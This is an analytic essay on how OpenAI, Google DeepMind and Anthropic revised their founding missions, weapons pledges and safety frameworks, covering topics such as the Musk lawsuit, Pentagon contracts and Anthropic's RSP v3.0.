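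More of the founders' thinking came out when Elon Musk, one of their number, sued OpenAI. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling from January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the largely undisputed history. The founders had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology. OpenAI also applied for exemption from tax. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it wrote in the application that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, or "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". (A spokesperson has since said that OpenAI believes developing products is the best way to accomplish its mission.)

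People gave OpenAI money on these terms. Musk donated about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office space, and Microsoft supplied discounted computing power in exchange for being named as a sponsor.

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". That September Musk threatened to stop his funding unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman also reassured Musk. Two months later, Brockman wrote in private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they formed a b-corp (a for-profit company with a social purpose) within three months, "then it was a lie". In January 2018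 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground".

Founders are rarely so blunt about how useful a mission is. But Brockman was writing about the nonprofit form, not safety, and at that stage of the case the judge had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. Brockman also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", so he seems to have felt somewhat bound by the promise.

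### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, shortly after Musk left the board. The mission was now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others do so. OpenAI also made commitments in the Charter under four headings.

Under the heading of broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It then said that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. This had some legal basis in 2018, because the directors of a charity owe duties to its charitable purpose. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the state attorney general and a few people with a special interest, such as trustees and some donors,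 can enforce such a purpose, but ordinary members of the public cannot. OpenAI was already preparing for people with something to gain, as it said it expected to need "substantial resources" and would act to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

The most unusual commitment, listed under long-term safety, was meant to avoid a rushed race to AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

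Keeping this promise could end OpenAI's business, but OpenAI risked almost nothing by making it, because it owes nothing until a rival meets several conditions. The rival must have the right values, take safety seriously, and come close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI named no outside judge of these conditions, so a company that presents itself as the careful one would have to decide that a competitor was also careful and closer to AGI.

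Suppose OpenAI thinks it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and that a careful rival has a 55% chance. The rival has passed the suggested threshold, but so has OpenAI, which can say that nobody got close before it did. If the rival makes the same estimates in its own favour, neither company has a reason to stop. The promise is therefore least likely to apply when several companies are about level, which is also when the race OpenAI feared is most likely.

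A rival would also struggle to enforce the commitment to stop, because the Charter is a statement of principles, not a contract. Any binding agreement would come only after OpenAI had decided to stop. The Charter also commits OpenAI to technical leadership, and a company that believes it must be at the cutting edge always has a reason to continue.

Under the last heading, cooperation, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. In its tax return for the same year, it dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. So openness was the first founding promise to weaken, and OpenAI gave safety as the reason. It soon had a commercial reason too, because in 2019 it granted Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of its models and could not make that model open source during the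 licence. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or commercial reasons.

### A cap on profits

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which would raise money from investors. Investors and employees could earn only a capped return, and OpenAI said the subsidiary would put the mission ahead of profits. The nonprofit stayed in control and would share in the profits once they exceeded the cap.

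The cap was so high that investors and employees would receive the first $250 billion or more before the nonprofit received anything. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and could earn up to $20 billion on it. In January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, with a limit that started at $60 billion and would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Caps this high matter only if a company does extraordinarily well, but they were arguably meant for that case, since a company that built AGI might earn far more than $250 billion.

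In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019.

After creating the subsidiary, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. The nonprofit kept little besides legal control of the company, so its influence depended on that control. The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists one employee and $14.7 million in assets, which plainly excludes the market value of its interest in the company. Its control was in question even before ChatGPT existed. In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit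 "from formal control". The stated reason was "private benefit risk", presumably the risk that regulators would object to a charity enriching private investors.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed him, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

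In Weber's terms, the board had legal authority and Altman had charismatic authority. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him, and the dismissal held for a few days, but OpenAI's staff did not accept it. If they all left for Microsoft, the board would have little left to govern. Employees also held financial stakes in the subsidiary, so their loyalty to Altman may have had as much to do with money as with his judgement.

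How far this tested the mission is debatable. The directors did not publicly accuse Altman of releasing anything dangerous. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI attributed them to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. However, directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know and can't oversee safety if they doubt what he tells them. A future board with a clear safety objection would also have to consider that employees might walk out.

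### The conversion of 2025

Investors helped bring about the next change of structure. In late 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without caps on profits. Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, arguing in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that taking control away from the nonprofit would breach a duty to the public and contradict OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control.

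OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit US company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and held 26% of the new company, while Microsoft held 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. Control depends mainly on who appoints the directors, and the Foundation kept that power. Gioino's claim that the Foundation gave up 74% of control confuses shares with control.

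The Foundation also exchanged its claim on profits above the caps for ordinary shares. In a simplified version of the earlier arrangement, with caps totaling $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received all profits above that amount.

| Total the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
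| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

The break-even point in this example is about $338 billion. The real figure differs because later investments had their own caps and the Foundation may earn more shares. But the charity clearly gains from the exchange if OpenAI does fairly well, and loses a great deal if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the caps were meant for.

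### How "safely" came and went

A US charity must describe its mission in its annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity should keep its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compiles the wording from OpenAI's returns for each year from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Goal or mission | Words about safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
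|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", and share plans openly | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | As before, without the sharing of plans | As before | Yes |
| 2020 | As before, but "humanity" without "as a whole" | As before | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
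| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As before, plus "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

OpenAI did drop "safely", as Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed, but the word had been in the mission for only two years. Gioino is wrong that it was in every earlier return, as the article's own list shows. The list also has five changes of wording, not the six in the headline. OpenAI made larger cuts in the same edit, removing the phrase "safe AI technology" and the statement that it was unconstrained by a need for financial return. Both had been in every return since 2016.

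The new wording is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI had been using two official missions for years and now kept the shorter one. The opponents of the restructuring had themselves cited this wording in their letter as OpenAI's legal purpose. Elsewhere in the 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025, OpenAI still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and listed safety research among its achievements.

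OpenAI, quoted by Gioino, said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", it wrote. On this view, safety is a means of benefiting humanity, so the mission doesn't need to mention it.

This is reasonable, since AGI that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit everyone, but the two wordings could lead to different decisions. Suppose OpenAI could release a system with a 95% chance of enormous benefits and a 5% chance of disaster. A director might argue that the release would benefit humanity on average, but would find it much harder to argue that it would do so safely. Ebrahim also argues that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the Foundation nor the company mentions it in its mission. He is less convincing when he treats the changes as an explicit sign that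 OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products, because a sentence on a tax form is weak evidence of how a company tests its models.

In April 2026 Altman published new principles. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had kept the mission of benefiting all of humanity but now treated AGI as only one part of its work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the tone more personal and more political than the Charter's. According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, Altman mentioned AGI twice, down from twelve times in the Charter, and left out the promise to stop competing with a safer project.

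However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, with the promise in it, so it is unclear whether the company still means to keep that promise. A rival that asked for help could cite the Charter, and OpenAI could cite the newer document in reply.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance so far for a court to decide whether the founding mission bound anyone. He sued in August 2024, claiming that his donations had created a charitable trust, which requires whoever holds the property to use it for a particular charitable purpose. He argued that OpenAI had breached the trust by becoming a closed, for-profit business. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

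OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to sue, that there was "no charitable trust for Musk to enforce", and that it had made "no actionable misrepresentation" to him. Altman's 2017 message that he remained enthusiastic about the structure falls short of a promise, although Musk kept giving money after he received it.

Gonzalez Rogers refused the request in January 2026. She explained that only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state until 1964, when the state's supreme court allowed people with a special interest to sue too. In a later case, a court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had taken the donor's money for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery but had not hired anyone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could also sue as a donor. She described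 the evidence as unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, but sent the trust claim to trial.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a trust. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) quoted the court as saying the claims were "dismissed as untimely". Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the verdict form put the question of timing first, so once the jurors had decided it in OpenAI's favour, they did not have to consider the alleged breach.

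The time limit for the trust claim was three years, so the verdict implies that Musk knew or should have known by August 2021 that he had grounds to sue. OpenAI changed over several years, through steps such as a licence and a new subsidiary. When a company changes this gradually, a donor who relied on its mission can show little harm at the first step but may miss the deadline by waiting for a clear pattern.

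OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk had started a rival AI company in 2023, but that does not make his claim about the trust wrong. Musk said he would appeal, and he requested a separate final judgment so that he could do so straight away. By August 2026 the court had not issued that judgment. The judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute, and Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending.

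The verdict also removed a threat to OpenAI's expected stock-market listing, which The Free Press Journal said could be one of the largest ever for a technology company. A listing would bring in public shareholders, whose interests the directors would also have to weigh against the mission.

### Did the mission constrain OpenAI?

Investors and managers worked hard to loosen OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which suggests that it constrained them. In 2022 Altman wrote to Microsoft about the "challenges we've faced with our unusual structure", and investors later made $6.6 billion conditional on a new one. OpenAI also had obligations to the public that an ordinary start-up would not have had. Because it was a charity, its board could dismiss a celebrated chief executive, and two attorneys general had a say in its restructuring. The Foundation ended up with a 26% stake, which would be worth about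 $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI had at the time of the verdict.

The case against OpenAI is that it changed the terms of its mission whenever they became a burden. It cut back on openness, then took on investors, and later removed the cap on their profits. When the board used its greatest power and removed the chief executive, staff and investors forced it to reverse the decision within days. The promise to help a safer rival has so far required no sacrifice from OpenAI. No court has held the company to any version of its mission, and the current version is compatible with almost any business plan.

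The evidence on both sides is mostly about money and control. The mission affected who could profit from OpenAI and who could dismiss its chief executive. It did not stop the company from training or releasing a model in any of these episodes, though people worried about dangerous AI would most want it to do that. It may have done so less visibly, for example if engineers who believed in it delayed a launch, but a lawsuit about donations would be unlikely to uncover that.

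## Google DeepMind: the ethics board, the bid for independence and the weapons pledge

When OpenAI's founders agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, Google already owned DeepMind, a London laboratory with its own safety mission. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into one team. People sometimes likened this plan to the Manhattan Project, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. DeepMind had to maintain its mission inside a company that was already rich from other products, while OpenAI's mission came under pressure from investors.

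### An ethics board that outsiders couldn't see

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around $500 million. The sale reportedly came with the condition that Google set up an ethics board, though Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said it had no idea what that meant. Turner (2026), a research scientist who left the laboratory in 2026, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that another condition was Google's explicit promise never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Facebook apparently wanted to buy the company too, which put the founders in a good position to bargain, but they had much less leverage after the sale.

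DeepMind consistently refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. The Guardian asked many times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and dealt with confidential matters. Ordinary business confidentiality could explain keeping the discussions private, but not hiding the members' names. Without the names, outsiders could not judge whether the board was independent and had to take Hassabis's word for it.

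Mallaby's account suggests one reason for caution about outside members, which is that the people best qualified to oversee an AI laboratory could often start or fund a competitor. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where they heard the laboratory's plans. They then helped to found OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

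### The bid for independence

DeepMind's leaders also tried to loosen Google's control. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), quoting a Wall Street Journal report, says that one idea was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because the leaders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) describes another option, a partial spinout. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

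Such a board might understand the technology well, but its members would be reviewing projects that their employer wanted to sell. DeepMind had asked for a structure like the one OpenAI had at the time, with a nonprofit in charge, but Google had little reason to give up control of a laboratory it had paid for.

Hassabis came to doubt that a governance board would have helped. Turner quotes him as saying that one "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and describes him as relying on mutual trust and a say in decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but couldn't keep him out, which gives this view some support. Turner replies that an executive with a say faces the same crunch, while owning shares in the company and having friends among the people he would have to oppose. This reply is convincing on at least one point, since everyone could see OpenAI's board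 lose, whereas nobody outside Google knows how often Hassabis objected or what happened when he did.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race. The merged unit builds Gemini, Google's family of AI models, so separating DeepMind from Google would now be much harder.

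### What Google said it would not build

Google's best-known promise about AI came from a staff revolt rather than from DeepMind. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which included four kinds of application it would not pursue:

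- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and similar technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies that undermine human rights

The same year, DeepMind and its co-founders signed a separate pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

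Turner credits the principles with Google's decision in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. If he is right, this is better evidence of Google's commitment than anything in the ethics board's history, because a company that didn't mean the promise would have had good reason to keep bidding.

The promise also left a gap for general-purpose models. A missile guidance program clearly falls under the second item, but a model that drafts emails, summarises reports and sometimes helps an officer choose a target arguably does not, since injury isn't its principal purpose. A promise about applications also does little when a cloud customer chooses the application and the supplier can't refuse. In 2021, with the principles in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role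 in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract did not allow either company to deny its services to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military uses, but leaked training materials showed that its tools for face detection and object tracking were available to Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry.

### The revision of February 2025

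On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) used screenshots to show the earlier text in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The new text still mentioned international law and human rights, but it no longer named any use Google would refuse.

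Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. The post did not mention the deleted promises. US Senator Markey's office objected to this omission in a letter and called the new language vague. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the US privacy group EPIC, made a similar complaint about the wording. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change.

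Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that this isn't a principle, because a principle should settle the matter before anyone is tempted to weigh it up.

Suppose an army wants software that picks targets, and Google's managers believe it would save more lives than it took. They would have had to refuse under the 2018 list, but a balancing test lets them accept based on an estimate by people whose company wants the contract. Google can fairly reply that the estimate might be correct, and that a flat ban would also rule out some defensive work. Turner partly agrees, since he proposed contract terms that would have allowed missile defence. He and Google disagree more about whether any limit should be binding than about whether to work with armies at all.

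### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after revising its principles. It released the model without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google had promised to publish this kind of information at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card in April, a spokesperson said the model had gone through testing before release.

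The first safety report came almost a month after the release and didn't mention outside testers, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 28 April Google added that there had been outside testers but didn't name them. Reports over the next two months didn't name them either, or say whether any government had taken part.

That August, 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties signed PauseAI UK's open letter *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). TIME reported that the signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour its Seoul commitments. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) carried the company's reply that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

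But Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. Both statements can be true. A check after release can still lead to fixes, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

The campaigners said that Google's late report broke the spirit of one commitment and that its silence about government testing explicitly broke another. Neither charge shows that the model was dangerous, and Google did eventually publish a report. The parliamentarians' letter may have helped, since Google named the institute in its reply after months of not doing so. But they could use little beyond a public letter, because the Seoul commitments were voluntary.

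### Gemini on classified networks

Google's military work grew quickly after the revision. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that ran on Gemini. In March 2026 Google supplied AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for the Pentagon's unclassified work. In late April it signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

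*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, under the contract, the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that the contract bars these uses, but experts said the wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that if Google's safety filters stop the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove them.

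More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quotes their argument that Google could only be sure by rejecting all classified work, because it might otherwise never learn of harmful uses. This is also a problem for the balancing test, since Google can't weigh the harms of uses it doesn't know about.

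Turner had spent two months trying to get better terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Managers who overruled that body would have to tell AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who, as far as Turner knows, never evaluated it before Google signed. Turner concedes they may have had reasons he didn't hear about. He also reports that Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so it still refused some military work.

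Google had reason to fear retaliation if it refused to sign. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms, and Google was also exposed to antitrust action by the government. Money alone doesn't explain the decision, since deals of this kind were reportedly worth up to $200 million each, far less than the contract Google gave up bidding for in 2018.

Turner left, and in June a Google director resigned over the military contracts, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on saving energy in electricity grids, resigned over the company's contracts with the US and Israel. She described her old job to Breese as "building the nice face of the devil". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the researchers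 who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

Two more prominent changes are harder to interpret. In August Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a company. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner praised him for honouring it but acknowledged that nothing public linked his departure to the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google is investing in Dean's new company, which would be unusual if he had resigned in protest.

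Liguori spoke out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce this clause against former employees who criticised Google. Former employees are among the few people who can say anything useful about the safeguards, because outsiders can't inspect classified work and Google's staff may not know what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

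### Why the broken promise cost Google less

OpenAI had signed a similar deal with the Pentagon earlier in 2026. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said Google's terms were "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Yet Google faced less public criticism. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

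One likely reason is that Google's legitimacy never depended on safety. People use its search engine and email because they are useful and familiar, which in Suchman's terms gives the company pragmatic and cognitive legitimacy. Users who didn't choose Google for its principles have little reason to leave when it changes them. OpenAI, by contrast, had told the public that its first duty was to humanity, and had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use shortly before signing its own deal.

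There are other explanations. Google signed after OpenAI and xAI, when such deals were less surprising, and many of its staff didn't know about the contract. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. A comparison of only two companies can't show how much each factor mattered.

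Those who had joined DeepMind because of its mission felt most betrayed. One researcher there told Nolan of a long-standing "pride in doing AI for good". Some Pentagon officials had also taken the old promises seriously. The New York Times reported that in March 2026 they were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Maven eight years earlier and might do so again.

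## Published safety frameworks: what changed when they were revised

Google's 2018 list named things the company would never build, but most promises about dangerous AI models are conditional. Developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities count as dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other developers followed. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments, although a few laws now require them. Several developers have revised theirs, and comparing the versions shows how the promises changed.

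### How an if-then promise works

The original Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. Level 1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for the company's models at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

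Each level came with precautions. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would improve its security until criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would release the model only if leading experts, after spending dozens of hours on each topic, failed to get dangerous help from it. If a model reached level 3 before these precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

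This only works if the company notices the danger in time. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, which measures computing power and also counts improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set its warning tests to go off at about a sixth of the level that worried it. If the danger begins at 600 units, the tests go off at 100. In the worst case, a model passes a test at just under 100 units and isn't tested again until just under 400. That test sets off the warning, and Anthropic can stop with some room to spare before 600.

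Anthropic kept some discretion. If a model triggered a warning test that the company decided was too cautious, it could write a new test and continue training. Its board could amend the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could also imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. But it rejected ordinary competition as an excuse, writing in a footnote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat a catastrophic risk from its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too.

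Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by one of the company's researchers, recommended such policies to people campaigning for a halt to AI development, as a concrete proposal that their movement lacked.

Part of the plan worked. Anthropic (2026) reported that having to meet the level 3 standard pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Anthropic is describing its own success, but the safeguards exist, and the policy gave staff a deadline for building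 them.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's general promise to pause lasted a little under two and a half years. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still referred in its opening to "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, did not include that commitment.

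Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its level 3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that can resist theft by well-resourced attackers, are mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out planned improvements to its protections, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

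Anthropic still has a promise to delay what it calls highly capable models, but whether it has to delay one depends on its competitors. For now, the term means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
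| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A careless competitor has such a model or is close to one, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from the other two, is the race that people worried about AI fear most.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It wrote that if one company stopped to install safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

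Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. The think tank RAND described the highest security standard Anthropic had in mind, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

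The argument against pausing alone has a real basis, but it depends on rivals ignoring the pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, think that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act together. A Risk Report that concludes the danger is too high, and then justifies release anyway, would not have the same effect. As with the argument for joining the race, if every company accepts Anthropic's reasoning, nobody stops. Williams and Freund therefore conclude that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

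They nevertheless came round to the new version after disliking it at first. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive precautions. Their remaining worry is that Anthropic mostly marks its own work. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Reports. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. (If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the Trust must also approve.)

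### Was the pledge ever a constraint?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day it came out. He acknowledged that the old policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. "That's not how commitments work", the critic wrote. The discussion also includes a claim that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this,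 but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He said he had always hoped such policies would lead to regulation, and that he had openly discussed escape clauses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about catastrophic risk from AI, said the change showed he had been right to call the policy empty. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him, and one of its readers then asked where he had said that before the change.

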